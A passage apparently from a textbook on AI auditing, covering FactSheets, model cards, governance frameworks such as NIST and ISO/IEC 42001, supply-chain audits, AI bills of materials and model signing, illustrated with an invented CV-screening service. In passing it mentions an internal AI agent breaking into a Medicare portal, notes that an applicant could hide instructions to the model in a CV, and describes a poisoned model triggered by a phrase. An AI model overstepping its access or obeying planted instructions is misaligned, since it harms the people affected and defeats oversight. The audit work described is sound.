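2. Ask the people who will supply the facts what they know and what they could easily record.
3. Write a template, which is a list of questions grouped by topic.
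4. Fill in the template as a trial, to find questions that are unclear or missing.
5. Have the people who built, tested and deployed a real model fill it in.
6. Have real readers try to use the result in their work, and ask what is missing, unnecessary or confusing.
7. Improve the template and write others for different readers.

The method draws on nearly two dozen FactSheets that the IBM researchers created for models and services whose uses ranged from translation to predicting crop yields. They concluded that no single template would suit every case. A start-up that sells software for detecting objects in images might need little more than a description of its purpose, inputs and outputs, while a company in a regulated industry might need over 100 pages.

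A complete FactSheet took up to 24 working hours, about half of them spent gathering readers' feedback and revising. Richards and colleagues report that three teams at IBM responded very positively, and that data scientists found it easier to write for a reader they could picture. These reports are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a trial of whether readers make better decisions. Tailored templates also make it harder to compare products, which many participants in the 2019 study wanted to do.

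IBM now sells software based on the idea. Version 5.4.0, described in IBM's *AI Factsheets*, records a model's purpose, its measured characteristics, and events as staff build and deploy it. Recording events as they happen should reduce the forgetting that Hind and colleagues observed. Since version 5.3.0, IBM has supported the software only as part of watsonx.governance, its software for managing AI models and their risks. The main readers IBM describes are validators and approvers, who decide whether a model is ready for use. The 2018 proposal was for suppliers to inform their customers, whereas this product mostly helps organisations track their own models. An outside auditor can still use these records if the organisation shares them.

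### A FactSheet for the screening service

A short FactSheet for the invented screening service might contain these answers:

| Group | Question | Vendor's answer in version 1, January |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the service for? | Ranking applicants for office jobs. We have not tested it for other jobs. |
| Performance | How accurate is it? | It agrees with recruiters on 81% of 1,000 CVs. We ran this test ourselves. |
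| Safety | Is it biased? | N/A. We do not ask for applicants' ethnicity. |
| Safety | How do you monitor drift? | We compare each month's scores with January's. |
| Security | How could someone abuse it? | An applicant could hide instructions to the model in a CV. We have not tested for this. |
| Lineage | Which language model does it use? | The model supplier's version of 12 January. |
| Lineage | What was the model trained on? | Unknown. The model supplier treats this as proprietary. |

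An auditor could use it to answer some questions but not others:

| Audit question | Answer from the FactSheet | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Has the vendor tested the service for warehouse jobs? | No | None |
| Which language model scored applicants in February? | The version of 12 January | Logs, to confirm that the vendor recorded every change |
| Is the 81% correct? | Cannot tell | The vendor's test data, or a new test |
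| Does an applicant's name affect the score? | Cannot tell | A paired test |
| Could the model's training data explain a bias? | Cannot tell | Information from the model supplier |
| Why did a particular applicant miss the shortlist? | Cannot tell | The applicant's log entry and the employer's cut-off |

The FactSheet is most useful for finding out what the vendor has and has not promised. If the employer uses the service to hire warehouse staff, it cannot claim that the vendor said the service was suitable for that. The "N/A" under bias suggests that the vendor has never run a paired test, so the auditor should probably start there. If the model supplier had written its own FactSheet, the vendor could attach it to answer some of the questions about training.

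### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Other kinds of documentation describe different parts of an AI system. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which record where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. In a 2019 paper, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which report a trained model's intended uses and its test results under various conditions. Companies that release leading language models now often publish system cards, which also cover safeguards and tests of the model in use.

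| Document | Object | Usual author | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | The people who created it | Developers who may train or test a model on it |
| Model card | A trained model | Its developer | Developers who may use or adapt the model |
| System card | A model together with its safeguards | The company that releases it | Customers, researchers and policymakers |
| FactSheet | A model or a complete service | The supplier's staff, each for their part of the work | Customers, internal approvers and regulators |

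Documents with similar names can have very different contents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five leading models. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety tests, including attacks by several outside organisations. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 went into the most detail about the system as a whole, while Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised the environmental footprint and safeguards.

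None of these documents would describe the screening service. A system card for the supplier's chatbot might not even describe what the vendor buys, because the vendor may get the model without the chatbot's filters. The vendor would still have to write a FactSheet about its own instructions, filters and tests.

### How complete the documents are

Most measurements of documentation cover model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the site's 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They found cards for 498 and safety-related content for 376, but they searched for keywords, so these figures do not measure how useful the content is. Safety sections often gave only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content,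 without stating how the developer had tested the model or when its safeguards failed.

Chae and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a model's download count and the number of these keywords in its card. The developer's identity mattered more. This counts against the hope that customers would reward good documentation, although people who download a free model may be less demanding than companies that pay for a service.

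Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, studied 97,940 models on the same site. They used software that converts a model's public information into a machine-readable record and scores how complete it is. On average, the model-card part of the records was only 19.5% complete. Training or test datasets were present in 39.4% of records, technical limitations in 16.7% and an assessment of safety risks in 9.8%. Nearly every record had a description of the model, but the description had meaningful content in only 0.22% of records.

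Some of these gaps probably exist because the software missed information that was there. It found no statement of intended use for any model, yet *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular model cards. Inconsistent headings may be part of the reason, since Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in model cards, including 97 for information about usage. The low scores that Erfan and colleagues reported are therefore better evidence that software cannot easily find the information than that developers never wrote it.

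Language models can now draft model cards, but they need source material. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, a 2026 experiment, withholding a model's research paper left considerably more sections empty. Automation may save developers time, but it cannot recover unrecorded decisions.

Large AI companies do not disclose everything either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, the same problem as in the fingerprint example. Companies often published test results without enough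 detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators and set a higher bar for several of them. Some of the fall is probably due to the harder test. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before.

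Scores for documentation depend heavily on what the scorer looks for, so a buyer who saw only one score could get the wrong impression. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%, among the best developers, in the same month that Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety tests and critical risks such as cyberattacks, which xAI's documentation concentrates on. They also used language models to grade what they found in public sources. Wan and colleagues' index gives much more weight to training data, computing resources and what happens after release.

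### The EU's documentation form

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the language model in the screening service, to keep technical documentation for regulators. They must also give information to companies that build the models into their own products. The vendor is such a company, so it has a legal claim to information that the provider might otherwise withhold.

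The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that gathers the necessary information in one place. Providers that sign the voluntary code commit to keeping the form up to date. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* from the technology-law society SCL.

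The vendor could use the form to fill in some of the blanks in its FactSheet, such as the general type and origin of the training data. The form would not show whether the model scores CVs fairly, because the supplier need not have tested the model for hiring. Providers also do not have to publish the completed form, so applicants and journalists may never see it.

### Whether precise metrics can replace outside tests

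Arnold and colleagues argued that suppliers could avoid "the onerous requirement of third-party testing" if each metric were defined precisely enough for customers to reproduce the results. They wanted the metrics and test conditions to be standardised, because suppliers choosing their own would pick flattering ones. Their argument works well for properties that customers can measure easily. For example, customers will soon notice if a service doesn't respond within the two seconds its supplier claims.

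Checking the vendor's claim of 81% agreement with recruiters is harder. An employer that tests 100 CVs gets a result with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. To reduce this to 2.4 points, it has to pay recruiters to judge 1,000 CVs. If 200 employers each did this, they would need 200,000 judgements, while one independent laboratory could test the claim for all of them with 1,000. Third-party testing may burden the supplier but cost much less overall. Arnold and colleagues observed that many businesses lack the expertise to evaluate AI services.

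Precise metrics also do not help if the supplier tests on its own training data, or if the service treats test inputs differently from real ones. An outsider may also think of questions the form leaves out. Even if the vendor's figure of 81% is exactly right, the service could still take four points off applicants with minority names.

Recent critics have also argued that disclosure is not enough, but for other reasons. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that private disclosure cannot create the trust and accountability that public transparency can. This is a fair objection to the EU's form, but it concerns who can read the results, not who should produce them. A supplier could meet it by publishing a FactSheet full of its own tests. Chae and colleagues argue that model cards can pass on information but cannot limit a model's use or settle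 who is responsible for harm, so they propose better usage policies and licences as well. Hind and colleagues came closer to the issue of who should produce the results. In 2019, they asked whether companies' own reports were sufficient or whether a third party should validate them, but they left the question open.

The employer could reasonably take the vendor's word about the screening service's response times and file formats. It should not take the vendor's word about bias, because the vendor has a motive to overlook bias and the employer would struggle to detect it with so few applicants of its own.

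Arnold and colleagues forecast that FactSheets could eventually lead to third-party certification, but probably only for applications with the very highest stakes, regulated business processes, enterprise applications and services that originate in the public sector. They compared these with children's toys, for which a supplier's declaration is not enough. These categories cover more than "very highest" suggests. They include the screening service, an enterprise application that affects people's livelihoods, so by this forecast a FactSheet might not be enough for it.

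## Governance frameworks for organisations

A governance framework is a set of roles, processes and records that an organisation uses to manage the risks of its AI systems. The vendor in the invented example answered the question about bias in its FactSheet with "N/A". A better form might not have helped, because nobody at the vendor was responsible for finding out whether the screening service was biased. Under a governance framework, a named employee would have had to test the service for bias before launch, someone else would have had to approve the result, and both would have left a dated record.

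A governance framework makes an audit much easier. Without one, the auditor has to work out from interviews and old emails who approved a change, such as a new language model, and which checks were done first. Financial companies often divide the work into three "lines of defence", which Mökander describes as management, internal auditors and external auditors. Each has a different role, so if one makes a mistake, the other two might catch it.

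Records also let an auditor check a sample instead of everything. Suppose the vendor's procedure requires a bias test before every change to the service, and the vendor made 200 changes last year. An auditor who examines 30 of them at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one missing test if the vendor skipped 20, but only a 48% chance if it skipped four. One of those four could be the change of language model, so the auditor should also examine the riskiest changes.

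An auditor checking that a vendor tested every software release for bias should sample from the release log and look for the report that belongs to each release. An auditor who instead picks 30 reports from the vendor's folder of bias tests will never discover a missing one.

### Auditing a process and auditing a product

A process audit examines how an organisation works, while a product audit examines what a system does. An organisation can pass one and fail the other. Suppose the vendor's policy requires a paired test every quarter, allows scores to differ by up to five points between names, and requires the head of compliance to sign each report. A process auditor finds four signed reports, all on time and each showing a gap of about four points, and concludes that the vendor follows its policy. A product auditor who requires equal scores finds that the service is biased.

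A good process auditor would also have asked why the policy allows five points. An organisation audited only against its own rules can pass by writing lenient ones.

A start-up with no written procedures may have built a fair service, but its customers have little reason to expect the next version to be fair. A product audit describes the version the auditor tested, while a process audit gives some evidence about future versions. Engineering experience supports doing both kinds of audit. Mökander cites safety research that found most accidents stem from flawed requirements or mistakes in handling rather than the failure of a technical component.

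### An internal audit in five stages

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out SMACTR, an audit named after its five stages that a company's own staff carry out before launching a product. They call the work "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", in contrast to the usual pace of AI development.

| Stage | Main documents |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Statement of the company's principles, product requirements, ethical review, social impact assessment |
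| Mapping | Map of the people involved, overview of the system, review of past records, notes from interviews |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of required documents, model cards, datasheets |
| Testing | Test results, chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Plan for reducing risks, design history file, summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two imaginary products, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

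During scoping, the auditors work out what the product is for, whom it could harm and whether similar products have caused trouble. The auditors barely examine the system itself at this stage. Independent experts and members of marginalised groups take part, since developers may not notice their own assumptions. The auditors can also ask reviewers to imagine later regretting their first assessment.

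During mapping, the auditors establish who built what and interview the engineers. Decisions that are each sensible can still combine to create a fault that nobody chose. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences. A false alarm from the child-abuse detection tool could separate a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The photo booth might exclude people with autism, or people from cultures where smiling in a formal photograph is unusual.

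Artifact collection means gathering the documents that the product team should already have written. If some are missing, the auditors may make the team write them or write them themselves. The photo booth's datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, which suggests testing the booth on older faces.

The auditors do most of their testing in the fourth stage. They try inputs designed to trigger the failures on their list, then rate each risk as high, medium or low according to how likely and severe it is. In the example, they find that the smile detector works less well for some under-represented groups.

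In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The photo booth can go ahead if the team retrains the detector on more varied faces and leaves the smile trigger off by default. The company might delay or cancel the child-abuse tool. An audit after launch could recommend the same thing, but by then the tool's mistakes would already have harmed some families.

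All the documents go into a design history file, an idea from the medical-device industry, so that a later auditor can reconstruct the main decisions. Raji and colleagues acknowledge the framework's main weakness, which is that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. They hoped that outside auditors would also use such records, which would help with this problem. Verma and colleagues add that outsiders distrust internal audits partly because companies conduct them in different ways and rarely publish the results.

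The framework leaves the company to decide which products to audit and what level of performance is acceptable. For example, if the smile detector works less well for one group, the company must decide how large a gap to accept. Raji and colleagues think ethics could borrow the idea of tolerable risk from safety engineering, but they call this a challenging problem.

### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the best-known American framework. It is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any industry. It divides risk management into four functions. One of these, Govern, applies to the whole organisation, and organisations can apply the other three to a particular system.

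- Govern: set policies, assign responsibilities, train staff and keep an inventory of AI systems.
- Map: establish what a system is for, whom it affects and which parts come from other companies, then decide whether to go ahead at all.
- Measure: test the system before release and regularly during use.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, respond to them, and make sure that somebody can switch the system off.

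NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks these functions down into 72 items. One is to document the risks that remain after an organisation has done what it can to reduce them, including risks to the companies that buy its system. Under this item, the vendor would have to document the four-point gap if it could not remove it, so the employer would at least have a document to ask for.

Organisations may select the items that suit them, because NIST does not intend the list as a checklist. A company with five employees can therefore use the framework, but two companies can both claim to follow it while doing quite different things. An auditor should ask a company that makes this claim which items it adopted and why it left out the others.

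In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. That list does not include tests for bias, but it plainly covers the 2023 text on diverse teams. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) The draft keeps the four functions.

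Other frameworks are for the people who inspect organisations. The OCC (2026), a US banking regulator, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, for instance in credit decisions. It has 16 components, including testing, risks from vendors, documentation and auditability, and internal audit. Banks can read the same document to learn what examiners will look for.

### ISO/IEC 42001

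ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, people and processes an organisation uses to control its work on AI. An organisation must meet all the main requirements to claim conformity, whereas it can choose which items in NIST's framework to apply. An outside body can then certify that the organisation conforms to ISO/IEC 42001.

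The standard describes a cycle that begins with senior managers setting an AI policy and assigning responsibilities. The organisation then assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, and chooses controls to deal with them. An annex lists 38 controls, covering subjects such as data quality, event logs and supplier relations. The organisation may leave some out if it justifies this in a document called the statement of applicability. It must audit itself at planned intervals, have senior managers review the results, and correct whatever falls short.

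The statement of applicability is a good starting point for an auditor because it records what the organisation has committed to do. If the vendor buys its language model from another company but has excluded the controls on suppliers, the auditor has found a problem before running any tests.

The standard sets no minimum level of accuracy or fairness. A vendor could meet every requirement and sell a service that takes four points off applicants with minority names, if it had assessed this risk and accepted it under its own criteria. The organisation also decides which of its activities the management system covers. If the system covers only the vendor's customer-service chatbot, the vendor's conformity provides no evidence about the screening service.

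### capAI and the three-layer proposal

In 2022, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues at the University of Oxford published capAI, a procedure for checking an AI system against the EU AI Act. It combines process and product checks and covers the system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. The company fills in an internal review protocol, which it can keep confidential, and a summary for the EU's public database. It can also produce a scorecard for customers. capAI is based on a draft of the Act, so a company using it today has to compare each step with the final text and the 2026 amendment.

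A company that trains a language model cannot foresee everything that others will build with it. In 2023 Mökander and three colleagues therefore proposed auditing language models in three layers. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, including its accountability structures and quality management. A model audit tests the model before release for properties such as robustness and truthfulness. An application audit examines whether a product built on the model works as intended and how it affects people over time.

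In the invented example, the model supplier would undergo the governance and model audits, and the vendor's service would undergo the application audit. Each audit's results are supposed to inform the others. If the model audit found that the model reads long documents unreliably, the auditor of the screening service would know to test it on long CVs. This only works if the supplier shares the findings. Each auditor may also be tempted to assume that another layer has covered an awkward question.

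Governance audits could also cover systems that customers never see, such as the internal OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal. Auditors could at least have asked who was checking the logs of internal agents, and how often.

### Bias testing under two frameworks

To see how the frameworks differ, suppose the vendor wants to check regularly whether an applicant's name affects the score.

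Under Raji and colleagues' framework, the audit team would list lower scores for minority names as a possible failure, run the 500 pairs of CVs before launch and find the four-point gap. It would rate the risk as high, and the launch would wait while the engineers worked on a fix. Raji and colleagues recommend repeating the test later as good practice, but their framework focuses on the launch and does not guarantee a new test when the supplier swaps the model in March.

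Under the NIST framework, organisations should also test systems during use. In the accompanying playbook, NIST suggests that they define how large a difference between groups they will accept, what they will do if the difference is larger, and how often they will check. The vendor might allow a gap of one point, test every quarter and after each model change, and suspend the service if the gap exceeds that limit. People who did not build the service should take part in the assessment.

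| | SMACTR | AI Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The vendor's internal audit team, with the engineers for the fix | Staff named in the vendor's policy, with experts who did not build the service |
| When | Before launch | Before launch, then at intervals the vendor chooses |
| Record | Test results, risk chart and plan, in the design history file | The accepted difference, the result of each test and the action taken |
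| What an outside auditor would request | The pairs of CVs, their scores, and proof that the launch waited for the fix | Proof that the vendor set the limit before seeing results, the test that followed the March change, and the name of the person who could suspend the service |

Both frameworks leave the vendor to decide which groups to compare, so it could test for bias by name every quarter and never check how the system treats career breaks. The NIST playbook suggests choosing the groups with the people a system affects, and mentions disability as something bias tests should consider. An applicant who had taken two years off because of illness might well have suggested testing career breaks.

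### Evidence from use

Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI against ethical principles. Their case study, published in 2022, found that the main difficulties were familiar to any large company. AstraZeneca had to apply the same standards across decentralised units, decide what the audit should cover, explain the changes to its staff, and measure whether the changes had made a difference. Better metrics for AI would have solved few of these problems. AstraZeneca is a huge company in a heavily regulated industry and has long experience of audits, so a small software vendor might face different difficulties.

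Accountants already audit ordinary IT systems by giving clients a set list of questions to answer with evidence. *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (Sewandono, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared 14 frameworks for auditing AI with four common frameworks and standards for IT audits. The AI frameworks had to cover more topics because AI systems affect more kinds of people. Software that tracks a model's performance could supply some of the technical evidence, but not evidence on topics such as human oversight.

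Sewandono also interviewed AI auditors at one Dutch accountancy firm. They drew each client's questions from several frameworks, but had trouble combining the questions and deciding which were relevant. Having more frameworks can therefore make an audit harder. Clients mostly wanted the audits to help them manage their reputation and relations with outsiders. Sewandono merged the 14 frameworks into one and tried it in a mock audit of Amsterdam's crowd-monitoring system, which produced a usable list of questions about privacy, transparency and fairness. The mock audit showed that auditors could carry out the procedure, but it did not show whether doing so would improve the system.

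It still seems unclear whether adopting a framework reduces harm. In 2023 Mökander noted that few researchers had studied AI auditing empirically, and thought academics should find out which procedures work because governments and companies both had an interest in promoting audits.

A convincing study of whether a governance framework works would be difficult. Companies that adopt one were probably more careful to begin with, so a simple comparison with other companies would make the framework look more effective than it is. Counting incidents could make it look less effective. If a vendor recorded three cases of bias in the year before it adopted a framework and 12 in the year after, it might only have started looking for them. Researchers would do better to run the same paired tests on many companies' products, before and after some of the companies adopted a framework.

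### Whether frameworks reward paperwork

Critics object that a framework mainly rewards companies that are good at writing documents. Mökander warns that safety audits, for example, can turn into box-ticking, which wastes money and makes accidents more likely by creating a false sense of security. A compliance officer at a vendor could copy last quarter's bias report, change the date and satisfy an auditor who checks only that the report exists.

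Raji and colleagues anticipated that checklists would have this problem. They recommend avoiding yes-or-no questions and relating the questions to real failures. A team can easily tick "yes" to "Did you test for bias?" without having done the work. It is harder to describe how the team tested for bias and what it found, although a language model can now write a plausible description in seconds.

Defenders of frameworks can reply that if companies did not produce bad paperwork, they would usually produce none. Verma and colleagues report that developers, who often work on several projects at once, tend to see documentation as optional and a waste of time. Auditors then lack details of how a company processed its data and what went wrong. A complete file is weak evidence that a vendor tests its service well, since anyone can fill one in, but a missing file is much stronger evidence that it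 does not.

An auditor can learn more from the paperwork by repeating some of the work behind it, which financial auditors call reperformance. Suppose the vendor's latest report, based on 500 pairs of CVs, gives a one-point gap between names. The auditor runs another 500 pairs on the same version of the service and finds a four-point gap. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, so the auditor would have good reason to doubt the vendor's other reports too.

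## Supply-chain analysis of data, models, labour and energy

An auditor who repeats the vendor's bias test can confirm the four-point gap between names without learning what caused it. The cause could be the vendor's instructions to the language model or the model itself, which another company trained, perhaps on data that a third company's workers labelled. The auditor could not tell which from the vendor's own records.

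The AI Now Institute (2018), then at New York University, recommended that audits cover the "full stack supply chain" of an AI system. This means tracking the origins and use of its training data, test data, models, software interfaces and other infrastructure throughout the product's life. It also means accounting for the energy the system uses and the work of people who label data and moderate content, often in poorer countries. The institute called such an account "a necessary condition for a more responsible form of auditing".

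An auditor needs to know an AI system's supply chain to find out where a fault came from, who could fix it, and whether making the system harmed anyone. Not every audit requires this knowledge, since a paired test can reveal bias without it.

### From the Amazon Echo to the screening service

The idea owes much to a study of the Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, by Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the institute, and Vladan Joler. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) describes how they traced everything needed to make, run and dispose of a single device. The chain ran from lithium mines in Bolivia through data labelling in southeast Asia, container ships and data centres to rubbish heaps in Ghana, Pakistan and China. The study was closer to a map than an audit, because it had no criteria that the Echo could pass or fail, but it showed how much an audit of the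 software alone would leave out.

A map of the invented screening service could start with a labelling company, whose workers choose the better answer from each pair the language model gives. The model supplier trains the model on these choices and on text from the web, using computers rented from a cloud provider. The vendor sends CVs to the model and passes the scores to the employer.

| Party | What it can see | What it controls | What an auditor might ask it to prove |
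|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling company | The answers its workers compare, and their pay | Pay, hours and training | That workers earned at least the minimum wage |
| Model supplier | The training data and the model's internals | Training, updates and terms of use | That it had the right to use the data |
| Cloud provider | The electricity and computing time used | The data centres | How much energy the model used |
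| Vendor | Its instructions, filters and logs | The design of the service and the choice of model | That the whole service treats applicants fairly |
| Employer | The scores, and how new employees perform | The cut-off score and the hiring decision | That it hired people lawfully |

A vendor that screens CVs using another company's model is responsible for the whole service but cannot see how the supplier trained the model, which is the most important part of the service. The supplier has that information but may not know that anyone is using its model to screen CVs.

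### Why responsibility is hard to locate

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but little beyond that. The vendor might know which cloud provider its supplier uses but never have heard of the labelling company. Assessing risk properly requires knowing both how a model was made and how people use it, and often no single company knows both.

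Assigning blame has long been difficult when many people in one organisation contribute to a computer system, but a chief executive can at least order all of them to hand over their records. Nobody has that authority over a whole supply chain, which can also change from one use to the next. For example, a vendor of CV-screening software might send most CVs to one model and those in French to another.

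Large providers also have more power than their customers. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a large provider depends little on any one customer, so it can offer standard contracts that limit its liability and let it change or withdraw the service. Davis and colleagues give the example of Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. An auditor of a service that depends on one supplier should therefore ask what would happen to the service if the supplier cut off access.

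Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft EU AI Act because it could make a customer responsible for how somebody else had trained a model. The final Act gives model providers duties of their own. It also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will give. For hiring systems, this rule now starts in December 2027. It should help the vendor, though a small company may not be able to negotiate much beyond the supplier's standard terms.

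### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, used mainly to find out quickly who is affected by a faulty component. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list. If researchers discover that a dataset contains stolen medical records, a hospital with these lists for all its software can search them for that dataset instead of writing to every supplier.

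The two widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. A short CycloneDX entry for the language model in the screening service might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "Language model",
  "version": "12 January",
  "manufacturer": { "name": "Model supplier" },
  "properties": [
    { "name": "file hash", "value": "unknown" },
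    { "name": "training data", "value": "unknown" },
    { "name": "licence terms", "value": "withheld" }
  ]
}
```

"Unknown" means the vendor does not have the information, and "withheld" means the vendor has it but will not share it. An auditor would ask the model supplier about the training data and the vendor about the licence.

The distinction comes from CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The US cybersecurity agency published it in July 2026 with 17 partner organisations from around the world. The guidance applies to all software, including AI. It asks for a new list of components with every new software version and lets customers treat a list as incomplete if its author withholds essential data.

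For the parts specific to AI, CISA refers readers to May 2026 guidance from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which sets out 50 minimum elements for the list. They cover the list itself and the system as a whole, along with its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The dataset elements include a provenance record, which states where the data came from and how people collected, cleaned and labelled it. The guidance is voluntary, and the group warns that a list is not enough unless companies connect it to tools that check for known vulnerabilities.

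A list's usefulness also depends on the information in it. Erfan and colleagues' study of models on Hugging Face showed that software can retrieve little of this information automatically.

### Combining FactSheets

A bill of materials identifies the parts of a system, and a FactSheet describes how well a part works. IBM researchers proposed FactSheets and wanted each supplier to write one for its own component. The company that assembled the service would attach these FactSheets to its own and add whatever was missing.

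Some facts, such as the origin of a dataset, carry over unchanged. Restrictions accumulate, so if the model supplier forbids the use of its model in hiring, the vendor cannot permit it. Accuracy is harder to combine. Suppose the PDF extractor reads 95% of a set of CVs correctly, and the model would score 90% of them correctly from a perfect copy of the text. Both steps would work for between 85% and 90% of the CVs, depending on how much their errors overlap. The vendor has to test the complete service to find the actual figure.

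The IBM researchers expected customers to force their suppliers to be more open, as retailers do. The comparison fits the screening service poorly because its vendor is one of the model supplier's many small customers, whereas a supermarket chain is often larger than the farms it buys from.

### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature can show who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains a common format for this. The publisher runs each of the model's files through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The publisher then lists the codes and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the codes and check the signature with the matching public key.

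Suppose an attacker replaces a model on a download site with one that gives top marks to any CV containing a certain phrase. The codes no longer match, so the check fails. But if the attacker had planted the phrase in the training data before the publisher signed the model, the check would succeed. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists both replaced models and poisoned training data among the risks of openly available models. A signature on the finished files helps only against replaced models. It also does not prove that the model is fair or that the publisher had the right to use the data. In 2025 Maruseac and colleagues were still working on adding more details to the format, such as the sources of training data.

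A valid signature does not prove which model is running, because companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes its files and can change its answers. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a verifiability gap. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the signature also does not record which site distributed the model. Somebody also has to check the signature, and although the chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the check must still be enforced manually when companies download models to run them.

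The invented vendor cannot check a signature, because it never receives the model's files. It can only resubmit its fixed set of CVs and see whether the scores have changed. A signature on a bill of materials shows who issued the list and that nobody has altered it, but the list may still be wrong.

### Two audits of training data

In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use to adapt language models to particular tasks. The auditors traced each dataset back to its creators' papers and web pages rather than relying on the licence shown on its hosting site. They recorded each dataset's licence, its sources and any older datasets it contained.

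Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they showed were wrong. Many of the errors made a dataset look freer to use than its creators intended. The group released a tool that lets developers filter datasets by licence, and later audited nearly 4,000 datasets of text, speech and video. Fewer than a third of these datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in them came from sources that restricted commercial use. A provenance record that lists only the dataset's own licence would miss most of those restrictions. Courts are still deciding when such restrictions bind somebody who trains a model, so an auditor can usually report them as a legal risk but not as a breach.

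The other audit concerned LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to images on the web, with captions. The German non-profit LAION compiled it, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse.

Nobody could look at billions of images, and possessing some of them would have been a crime, so Thiel started with entries that LAION's own software had rated as very likely to be unsafe. He had their digital fingerprints compared with those of known abuse images, then searched for entries similar to the matches and asked child-protection organisations to verify the results. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links had stopped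 working and fingerprints can only match images that somebody has already reported.

Even a random sample of 100,000 entries would have had only about a 5% chance of including any of the 3,226.

LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version without 2,236 links that it had matched to lists from child-protection organisations and Stanford. The new release did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old version. Around the same time, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other people had copies. Bills of materials would have let companies find out quickly whether their products used a model trained on LAION-5B, though they would still have had to replace the model.

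### Measuring energy

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption. It expected this to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and stream films, so they are of little use for auditing a single AI product.

Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. That figure included the AI chips, other processors and memory, idle machines on standby, and overheads such as cooling. Counting only the AI chips while they were working gave 0.10 watt-hours. An auditor comparing two products therefore has to check that both suppliers counted the same things.

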